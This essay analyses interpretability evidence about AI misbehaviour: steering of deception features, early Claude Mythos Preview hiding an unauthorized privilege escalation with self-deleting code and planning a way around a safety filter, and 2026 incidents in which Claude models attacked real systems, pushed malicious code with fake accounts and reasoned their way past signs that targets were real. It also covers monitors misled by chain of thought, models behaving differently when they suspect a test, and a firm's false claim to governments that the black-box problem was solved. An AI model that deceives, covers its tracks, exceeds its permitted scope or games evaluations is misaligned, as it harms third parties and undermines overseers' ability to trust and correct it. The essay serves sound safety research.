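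The inference from steering is also less secure than it looks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar experiments on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations. In one transcript, the model was searching a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the search less likely, because the model more often stopped and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, because the model no longer considered the idea. Anthropic thinks that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so strengthening them a lot can trigger a refusal.

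Something similar could have happened in Llama. Strengthening a deception feature might make the model more wary of deceiving, so that it refuses to make a claim about experience that it represents as doubtful. The lower TruthfulQA score counts against this, since a more careful model should have answered more questions correctly. But the example shows that researchers can't infer what a feature means just from whether strengthening it makes a behaviour more or less common.

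Berg and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that turning the features down weakens everything the model learned from its safety training. The same steering had little effect on how readily the model produced violent or sexual text, and it produced no claims of experience under the other instructions. They accept that a partial weakening remains possible, and they suggest studying models that were never trained to deny consciousness.

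Researchers could help separate the readings by turning the features down and asking the model questions with known answers, such as whether it ate breakfast, has a sister, or can feel its feet. The model should say no if the honesty reading is right, but sometimes yes if the character reading is right, since a person would. If it did say yes, its claim to be conscious would be much less informative.

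A classifier that recognises which statements a model represents as true could test whether steering changed the model's belief. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* used such classifiers without steering and found no reliable sign that the models' denials were insincere. The LessWrong comment proposes combining the classifiers with steering. If the classifier treated "I am conscious" as false before steering and true afterwards, that would suggest that steering had changed the model's belief rather than revealed a truth it was suppressing. Researchers should also steer with random directions of the same strength, because these can have surprisingly large effects. In Luikham's experiment, random directions turned 35% of a small set of fabrications into honest answers.

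### "Strategic manipulation" in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used named features to search for misbehaviour during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It listed concepts, including deception and cheating, and built pairs of texts with and without each one to find features that distinguished them. It flagged any transcript in which at least one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. With 50 unrelated features, this threshold would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

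Anthropic knew that many of these activations would be uninteresting, so it used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups and threw out groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. This is a sensible way to find cases to investigate, but we can't use the published examples to estimate how often "strategic manipulation" is active for innocent reasons, because Anthropic removed the innocent cases it recognised.

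In the most widely reported case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found what it called a "sneaky" way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. It wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. During the cleanup, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active, and a tool that describes activations in sentences produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that this tool can make up details.

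The labels matter a lot here because the written explanation is plausible. They matter much less in another case, where the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then reasoned in writing that its margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone reading that can see an attempt to avoid suspicion. Features for manipulation were also active, but the evidence would be nearly as strong without them.

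A third episode shows how much a label's meaning can shift within one document. A safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the block and then planned a way around it, while features for secrecy and policy violations were active. After a close look, Anthropic concluded that these features tracked the circumvention of a check, not a belief that it was wrong. The verbal descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Yet the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* also summarizes what appears to be the same episode and two others, and concludes from the features that earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The two statements are compatible, since someone can deceive and think it justified, but the summary makes a much stronger claim.

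Anthropic stated that it had done these analyses on various early versions, which might not represent the final model, and that it had not seen the cover-up behaviour in the final version. The headline of Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* continues "and tries to hide it", which describes the model as a whole, in the present tense. The opening paragraphs mention early versions, but readers learn only well into the article that the examples seem to have been confined to them. The article also reports that the model emptied some files despite "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which is the name of a feature, and calls this an action that the model "perceived as shameful". The model had no tool for deleting the files, and emptying them was a valid solution to the task.

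TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* kept the word "features" and the quotation marks. The three summary points under its headline do not mention that the behaviour came from early versions of the model, although the article mentions it twice. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, does attribute the behaviour to earlier versions, but it repeats the labels for concealment and strategic manipulation without discussing what they mean.

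A critic may rightly object to one of these headlines and still have no argument against Anthropic's analysis. The labels also aren't the only evidence of the cover-up, because the model wrote code that deleted itself.

People can dispute a word while accepting all the measurements behind it. In July 2026, a critic of Anthropic's paper on a "workspace" inside its models openly accepted the experiments but rejected the framing around the word "conscious". This objection is more useful than a general complaint about overclaiming, because everyone can still use the results. The critic also has to suggest a better description.

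### How researchers can defend a label

Causal tests are the usual reply to a disputed label, and they do rule out some labels. If removing a "deception" feature has no effect on any lie, it's hard to see why anyone should worry about it. But Lim and colleagues' features passed a causal test, and "confidentiality" is still the better name for them. A failed test isn't decisive either, because a feature that fails a steering test may still help detect deception. Luikham found that the best steering directions came from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, where a probe for unprompted deception was right only 53% of the time.

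A better way to test what a feature means is to check each label's predictions on new cases, provided that the competing labels predict different things. For the thriller feature above, that means finding texts like those in the lower rows of the table. Researchers can also start from behaviour and label the features later. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on LessWrong, uses 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, a model given the same prompt hid its objective in one response and admitted it in the other. This controls for the topic of the prompt but not for the wording of the response, so a feature for apologies might separate the two groups quite well.

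Less dramatic names for features would prevent some of these disputes, though a bare number such as "Feature 5665" would be of no use to legislators. "A feature that responds to passages about concealment was active while the model wrote code to delete its own changes" is longer than "the model was hiding its tracks", but to challenge it, a critic would have to dispute either the passages or the code. However, careful wording can also make a real danger sound minor. Gupta and colleagues accept that words like "deception" are useful shorthand for policymakers, but ask that each study define the word by something observable, such as false statements that earn the model a reward when it has access to the correct information.

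They also propose that researchers state which of three levels of evidence they have. Behavioural evidence (L1) shows what a model does in a given setting. Functional evidence (L2) shows that the behaviour has harmful consequences in realistic use, such as misleading people. Causal-mechanistic evidence (L3) shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions that rule out other explanations. They hold up research on refusal as an example of L3. In that research, removing one direction from several open models made them stop refusing harmful requests, with little change to their general abilities. It probably helped that "refusal" describes something anyone can see in a transcript, whereas "deception" usually implies an intention.

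By this standard, Berg and colleagues have good L1 evidence that certain instructions produce claims of experience. They also have L3 evidence that steering these features in Llama changes how often it makes such claims, but not that the features control honesty, because the other explanations remain possible. Anthropic has L1 evidence that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview covered up what they had done, but an active feature doesn't establish whether "strategic manipulation" was part of the reason.

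A developer could abuse these levels by demanding L3 evidence before taking any action. Gupta and colleagues anticipate this, noting that industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They think L1 evidence is enough to justify monitoring a model, reporting incidents and bringing in outside evaluators, and that L2 evidence gives a stronger basis for restricting the model's use. A company that found self-deleting code in its transcripts would therefore have reason to investigate even if every feature label were wrong.

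## What Claude believed during the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched more than 141,000 test runs for such cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests. The records showed what the models did, but not whether they knew their targets were real.

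### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence for this was Claude's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in which Claude regularly called the internet simulated. Others repeated the claim without that qualification. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos a day later, discussed the incidents under the title *When AI doesn't know the target is real*.

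A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but also blamed two faults in the models themselves. These were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer analysis, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth incident. The analysis said that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The original mistake was therefore to take Claude's statements too literally. Those statements were behavioural evidence that anyone could read, so the mistake had nothing to do with interpretability.

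It is not obvious what it means for a model to believe something, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about it. But at least three explanations of Claude's statements are worth separating:

- **Honest mistake.** The model weighed the evidence sensibly and got the wrong answer.
- **Biased belief.** The model misread the evidence in whichever direction let it continue, without representing the truth anywhere.
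- **Pretence.** The model represented its targets as real while writing that they were simulated.

### Evidence from transcripts and reruns

The most serious of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later tested whether the model could have recognised the real internet by showing each action's result from the transcript, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

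This comparison is not entirely fair. The model in the incident had read instructions saying that it had no internet access, and the copies hadn't, so some of the difference could be sensible reasoning from different information. But the instructions would justify believing in a simulation only until the model had seen enough realistic results, and the transcript contains almost 1,900 actions. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic result was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one such result, a simulation would still be about 50 times as likely. After ten independent ones, the real internet would be about 10 times as likely.

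Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and later it was close to zero for long stretches, although the model had seen more and more signs that the internet was real. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic told it that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% of the time, against 13%). Both results are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

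Separating a biased belief from pretence is harder. Anthropic tried *resampling*, which means editing a transcript and running the model again from that point to see whether it acts differently. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often as before, in about 45% of reruns. When the transcript included a line of output stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

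That last result is evidence against pretence. If the model had represented the target as real all along, being told it was real shouldn't have changed its behaviour much. However, a model that was looking for an excuse might also stop once the excuse no longer worked, so the experiment doesn't rule out pretence.

Resampling gave a clearer answer for another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. The model engaged with the company's site in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing a long-established business. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The researchers could therefore establish, without examining the model's activations,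 that its behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission.

### How a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text

The September assessment also used two tools that read activations directly. One was the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which consists of two language models. The first takes an activation as part of its input and writes a paragraph about it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. Both models score better in training when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

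A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle but uses a list of feature strengths instead of the paragraph. Words can't be adjusted in small steps as numbers can, so researchers train the first model by reinforcement learning. It tries different paragraphs, and training makes the ones that led to good copies more likely. Researchers don't give it correct descriptions to learn from because none are available.

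This means training rewards paragraphs for being useful to the second model, and a useful paragraph can contain mistakes. For example, the first model might describe an activation from when Claude is filling in a payment form as "The agent is on a real checkout page and is about to type a card number." This may help the second model produce a good copy, since most of the information is about checkout pages and card numbers. The word "real" might contribute nothing. If the second model has learned to ignore it, training gives the first model little reason to leave it out, even when the page is fake. The paragraph would then be wrong only about whether the page is real, which is the detail that matters in a dispute.

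Because the tool can make up details, Anthropic checked its output in two ways. In one, it generated five explanations of the same material and counted a signal only if it appeared in at least three. This should catch details that the tool invents at random, but not a mistake that it makes every time.

The other check compared the results with those of a second tool, the *template lens*. For each word, researchers average the activations that come just before that word in a large collection of text. They then score a new activation by how closely it resembles that average, so one that looks like the activations before "probably" scores highly for "probably". The template lens produces scores instead of sentences, so its output can't contain a made-up story, but a score for a single word can be interpreted in many ways.

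A more direct check would be to change "real" to "simulated" in the paragraph and see whether the second model reconstructs the activation less accurately. If it doesn't, the word "real" was probably not describing anything in the activation.

### How much the internal evidence added

Anthropic looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not stated. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Anthropic also applied the natural language autoencoder to the 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's explanations indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not.

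Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. I think even "weakly" may be too strong. Going by the control, about seven in ten of the uncertainty signals would have appeared anyway. The two tools also found different things, since one found uncertainty, which could have been about almost anything, and the other found claims that something was real.

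The word "real" is also ambiguous. One of the published explanations describes the agent confirming that a real checkout page had loaded. "Real" could mean that the page belonged to an actual payment company, or only that the page worked and wasn't an error message. The agent could have confirmed the second while believing it was in a simulation, just as someone playing a video game can find a real door among painted ones and still know it is a game.

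The conclusion in the explanation may also have come from the language model that wrote it, not from Mythos 5. When copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions in isolation, they mostly recognised them as real. A language model describing an activation full of details about a checkout page might draw the same conclusion from those details, even if Mythos 5 had not drawn it during the incident. Running the tool on a model that was in a convincing simulation, and had good reason to think it was in one, would show how often the tool produces "real" by itself.

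Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation when Mythos 5 answered questions about what it was doing. It found stable signals in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), such as an explanation that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this explanation may simply describe the text rather than be a sign of rationalisation, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it probably would have continued.

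Anthropic did have a comparison for an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents. It found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. The difference is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance if there were few answers in which the model stopped. The model said it wouldn't proceed in only 15 other answers to the question that produced the 210. If the signal occurred at the same 4.8% rate in those answers, there would be a 48% chance of finding it in none of them.

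So very little depended on the internal evidence. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. Without the internal results, the findings of biased reasoning and recklessness would stand, but the suggestion that Mythos 5's confidence was "perhaps not genuine" would lose much of its support. Neither tool changed the activations, so the results can't show that a hidden doubt affected what the model did. A deception probe might not have helped, because such probes often raise false alarms when a model is only playing a part.

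The assessment depends least on its evidence from natural language autoencoders, so the fact that they produce made-up claims is a weak reason to reject all of it. But the same objection would seriously undermine a headline such as "Claude knew it was hacking real companies", which can't be supported without that evidence.

### A second incident and the newer models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July, during cybersecurity tests for which it had deliberately given models internet access. Its first incident report described sustained action against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and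 used fake accounts to push for its approval. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses. AISI summarised its analysis in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), gives the details. The report relies heavily on chains of thought and on models' answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both come from the models under investigation and are hard to verify.

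Researchers recreated the incident in a simulation and gave each model a summary of the work so far. They then edited the summary in up to 16 ways to make it clearer that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. In some runs it continued even though the summary included an instruction to leave the developer alone.

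This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model. Timing may explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns followed it. AISI's corrections were inside a long summary of a plan that was already under way.

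Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. Mythos 5's most common argument, used in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file for Claude, but many real projects do too. All of the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack. The model called the developer simulated more often as the attack proceeded. But when another model reviewed the evidence from 25 of these runs, it found that the evidence pointed against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only one.

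AISI therefore reached its conclusion of "motivated reasoning" by studying text and behaviour, which is further evidence that Anthropic could have reached its similar conclusion without the internal results. The two investigations weren't completely independent, though, because they used similar methods and AISI used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run the simulations and classify the responses.

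Both organisations found that newer models behaved better:

| Share of simulated runs | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (September): at least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

The rows measure different things in different simulations, so 33% and 0.3% don't contradict each other. But someone could quote the first figure to claim that "newer models still do this in a third of runs," or the second to claim that "newer models have almost stopped."

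The September assessment and AISI's report differ less about the reason for the improvement than XenoSpectrum suggests when it reports that the two organisations disagree. Anthropic proposed that changes in training were responsible, and tested this by finishing the training of a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Järviniemi and colleagues don't respond to any such experiment. They say only that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test.

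Both could be right. Anthropic's experiment shows that extra training lowers the score in simulated tests, but the training might have done this partly by making the model better at spotting such tests.

The effect on a test result also depends on what the model suspects. A model that thinks the internet is simulated may attack more readily, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may instead hold back if it suspects its alignment is being tested, and so look safer than it is. "The model knew it was a test" could mean either, so no one can use it to adjust a result without specifying which.

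The chain of thought can't settle this, because a model may suspect a test without writing so. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. (Asking may also have given it the idea.)

Internal evidence could help to answer this question. Researchers could look for a direction in Mythos 5.1's activations that represents "this is an alignment test", separate from "this is simulated", remove it, and repeat AISI's tests. Awareness of the test would be a good explanation for the improvement if the attack rate rose towards 60%, and a poor one if it stayed near 0.3%. Either way, the researchers would have to remove random directions as a control, and check that the model could still carry out an attack and had no other way of representing the test. The experiment would provide the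 kind of estimate that cheema asked Anthropic for.

### Does the evidence have to be behavioural?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that evidence from inside a model probably won't persuade people that it is misaligned unless researchers can use that evidence to produce bad behaviour that a wide range of people can understand (*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*). Suppose an internal method indicates that a model is plotting against its developer, but nobody has caught it doing anything wrong. Acting on the finding might mean withdrawing a valuable product. The people deciding can't easily judge the method, and some of them will have reasons to doubt it.

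The incidents mostly support this. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, and AISI no longer gives models internet access in these tests. People could see that these precautions were sensible without knowing what Claude believed.

But behaviour that everyone can see may still be misinterpreted. Anthropic had the transcripts in July and read them far more charitably than it did in September. The Mythos 5 transcript also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged about 1% of actions with the chain of thought included and about 50% with it removed. The model's explanations had led the monitor to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake.

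The diagnosis changed mostly because of experiments on behaviour, which are more complicated than a transcript but still easy to explain. A legislator can understand that copies of the same model recognised most of the evidence as real when they saw it one piece at a time, but would need several paragraphs of introduction to understand the equivalent sentence about the template lens. So Greenblatt's argument about who can follow the evidence seems right, provided that "behavioural" includes experiments as well as what happened during the incidents.

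One objection is that people often act on evidence they can't evaluate. Juries accept DNA matches because of the method's record, though few jurors could explain how a laboratory produces one. People could come to trust an internal method in the same way if it repeatedly identified models that somebody had secretly trained to misbehave. The objection is good in principle, but natural language autoencoders are new and don't yet have such a record for questions about belief.

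A stronger objection is that behavioural evidence may be unavailable when it is most needed, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will leave nothing incriminating to show anyone. The dispute about newer models is a mild version of this problem. Greenblatt's argument implies only that internal evidence would be hard to persuade people with in such a case, not that it would be worthless. The experiment described above would make persuasion easier, since it could turn an internal finding into transcripts of a model attacking people once it no longer represents the situation as a test. A critic could still answer that the researchers had broken the model, so the control with random directions would be important.

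### What outsiders can check

All of this assumes that someone other than the developer can run the experiments. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and anyone can read it and disagree. People with access to the model can also ask it questions or rerun edited versions, as AISI did for its own incident. But they can't repeat the internal analysis, because the activations and the weights that produce them are private. Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder, applied it to its own model and interpreted the output. Subhash Kantamneni worked on both the tool and the assessment.

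Critics can fairly object that nobody outside the company can check the internal results, whether those results embarrass the company or reassure its customers. The objection is much weaker against the rest of the assessment. A company that refuses to give outsiders access to activations also can't reasonably dismiss their findings for resting only on text.

Independent inspection is a partial remedy. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents in its September assessment. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should let METR test the company's account of the incidents. The announcement doesn't mention access to activations, which METR would need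 to check the internal results.

Such access depends on the developer's consent, which can change from one model to the next. Weeks after the incidents, eWeek published *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Anthropic did not release the Mythos 5 transcript until its September assessment, so readers of the July report couldn't see how much evidence of being on the real internet the model had explained away. They had to rely on the company's account, which was based on a preliminary analysis because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A careful reader would probably have concluded that Claude had made an honest mistake, but could not have checked that conclusion against the full record.

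## The claim to governments that the black box had been solved

In late 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Senate, the US President and the UK House of Lords that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why an AI model gives the answers it does, had been solved. People who work on the problem pointed out that it had not.

### One claim in four documents

| Date | Who made the claim, and to whom | Decision at stake |
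|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Marc Andreessen, to a Senate forum on AI innovation | How Congress should regulate AI |
| 3 November 2023 | The firm and other signatories, in a letter to President Biden | How to carry out his executive order on AI |
| 6 December 2023 | Martin Casado, to a Senate forum on AI risk | Whether to restrict open-source AI |
| By early 2024 | The firm, in written evidence to a House of Lords committee | How the UK should handle large language models |

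Andreessen co-founded the firm and Casado is a partner there. At the Senate forums, experts met with a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer. His office's page *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists both Andreessen and Stella Biderman as participants. Biderman runs the research group EleutherAI and later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so at least one person at the forum had the expertise to correct Andreessen.

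Biden had signed his executive order four days before the letter. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) explains that the order would require developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on how they trained them and share the results of safety tests. The letter argued that such rules would hurt open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. One paragraph responded to people who want safety rules because nobody can follow a model's logic. It stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but did not name the advancements.

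The signatories made the claim look like an expert judgement. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, names Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen among the signatories, and mentions about a dozen others. According to the Press Herald, the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral and of the shopping platform Shopify also signed.

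A month later, Casado (2023) told senators in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that the industry's recent advances "have now solved this problem". The firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* for the Lords reuses other parts of his statement with the country changed. Casado warned senators about losing "America's place as a technological beacon", and the firm gave the Lords the same warning about Britain's place.

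The four documents therefore probably reuse one piece of drafting. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter. A policymaker who counted its signatures as a dozen or more separate expert opinions would have made the same mistake as a researcher who treats two probes trained on the same flawed texts as independent confirmation.

### Why the argument needed the claim

In the statement, Casado argues that open-source AI is safe because huge numbers of people can look through the code for flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". This works reasonably well for ordinary software, where a programmer who reads a bank's code can find the line that sends money to the wrong account. But a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of unlabelled numbers, and reading them tells a programmer almost nothing about whether the model will lie. Public inspection protects people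 only if the inspectors can recognise a flaw. The sentence about the black box implied that they could, and the safety argument for open models is much weaker without it.

If the claim had been true, it would have harmed the firm's case against regulation. A government could have required every developer to explain its model's decisions, and developers could have complied. The difficulty of explaining models is one of the better arguments against such a rule. Dean Ball makes this argument in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, opposing regulations that expect perfect explainability because neural networks may never be fully explainable. The firm would like his conclusion, and he reaches it without misdescribing the science.

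### How researchers answered

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was outside "the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". If Anyone Builds It also quotes Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4's sparse autoencoders, as saying in 2024 that people don't understand how neural networks work. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who aren't neutral, since they favour much stricter limits on AI than the firm does. But Nanda and Gao worked for companies that build these models, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made similar admissions. The writer Scott Alexander said in a post, reproduced on Scene Wiki, that no AI researcher would support what the firm had told the Lords.

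Researchers disagreed about who was to blame. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper of MIT partly blamed Anthropic. He had written down ten predictions about the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which was the one on Claude 3 Sonnet. By his count, the paper did three of the ten things on his list. It did not, for example, find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could. Casper thought Anthropic nonetheless promoted each paper as a breakthrough, and that this seemed to have led to the claim in the firm's memo.

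Cody Rushing pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much remained to be done. Nanda agreed, and accused the firm that made the claim of "bald faced lies to major governments" rather than of falling for hype. Casper called the replies basically fair but still wanted to know where the misconception had come from, and suggested that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed.

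That sentence can't have misled the firm, because it comes from the paper Anthropic published in May 2024, more than six months after the letter. Anthropic's work from October 2023, which found interpretable features in a small one-layer model, is a likelier source. Someone who saw that announcement might well have believed that something important had happened, but they would have had to go further to conclude that the same problem was solved for every model in use. Anthropic can't be responsible for that conclusion unless it drew the conclusion itself, and Casper doesn't show that it did.

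Nanda's word "lies" also goes further than the documents support. A lie requires the speaker to know that the claim is false, and the text of a letter doesn't settle what the people behind it believed, just as Claude's transcripts didn't settle what Claude believed. Carelessness would also explain the evidence, at least for Carmack, though it is a weak defence for a firm that advises governments about a technology it invests in.

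Both sides of this argument agreed that the claim was false. In January 2025 Nanda, Casper and two members of Anthropic's team, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, joined Sharkey and many others in publishing a long list of unsolved problems. Some of them now disagree in public about which methods are worth pursuing, but not about whether the black box problem was solved in 2023.

An example from a year after the letter shows how far there was to go. In late 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce examined a small Llama model and found that some of the parts most active during this answer usually responded to dates, Bible verses or the attacks of September 11. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity related to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the end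 of the demonstration because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's reasoning so directly, although the work explained only one mistake about two numbers.

### What "resolved" could have meant

"Black box" can mean a system whose insides nobody can see or one whose insides nobody can understand, and people easily confuse the two. A downloadable model isn't a black box in the first sense, since anyone can record every number it computes. Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Nanda's about the letter. He objects to news coverage that makes models sound mysterious, and says that the term refers to the scale and complexity of their weights, not to hidden moral reasoning.

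The letter uses the second meaning, because it defines the black box problem as one in which "the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent". The firm would have been right if it had meant only that people can look inside open models, which is the first meaning. But that didn't require any recent advancements, because researchers could always look at the numbers in a model they had downloaded.

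A second charitable reading is that researchers had removed the main obstacle and only had to finish the job. Some of them were nearly that optimistic. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, told The New York Times in May 2024 that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". An investor, who bets on where a technology is going, might describe such a problem as good as solved. However, Olah said in the same sentence that there were lots of other challenges ahead, and he was speaking after his team had tried the method on a commercial model. The firm had told governments six months earlier that the advances "have resolved" the issue. A senator deciding whether a rule is currently necessary has to know whether the problem has already been solved.

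Most of the firm's case against the executive order consisted of ordinary objections to regulation, which didn't depend on whether the black box had been solved. Casado told the Press Herald that having to report to the government would probably make new technology slower and more expensive to develop. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, was worried about the effect on open-source developers. Le adds that the White House had consulted only the leaders of large companies, and that startups rarely have anyone working full-time on compliance.

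Nobody yet understands how models work, and that was itself a good argument for open models, because it is a reason to let more people study them. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's internal analysis of Claude, but they can repeat experiments on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, which is why so much published interpretability research uses those models. The firm has since moved towards this argument. It signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. A passage that Willison quotes from the letter says open models let researchers "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". The passage doesn't claim that researchers will understand what they find, and the case for openness is little weaker without that claim.

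### Whether the claim had any effect

The senators who hosted the forums seem to have ignored the written claim by two partners at Andreessen Horowitz that the black box problem no longer existed. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which the senators published in May 2024 after hearing from more than 150 experts, treats the problem as unsolved. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, they wrote that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable". They asked committees to consider requirements for transparency and explainability in high-risk uses.

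The Lords committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, so the firm's paragraph was a tiny part of what it considered. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, was published in February 2024. Its opening paragraph mentions people who worry that machines will one day "far outstrip our comprehension". The report doesn't endorse this worry, and sets it beside the view that AI is over-hyped. But if the committee had believed that the black box had been solved, it would have had an obvious reply to the worry, and the paragraph doesn't include one.

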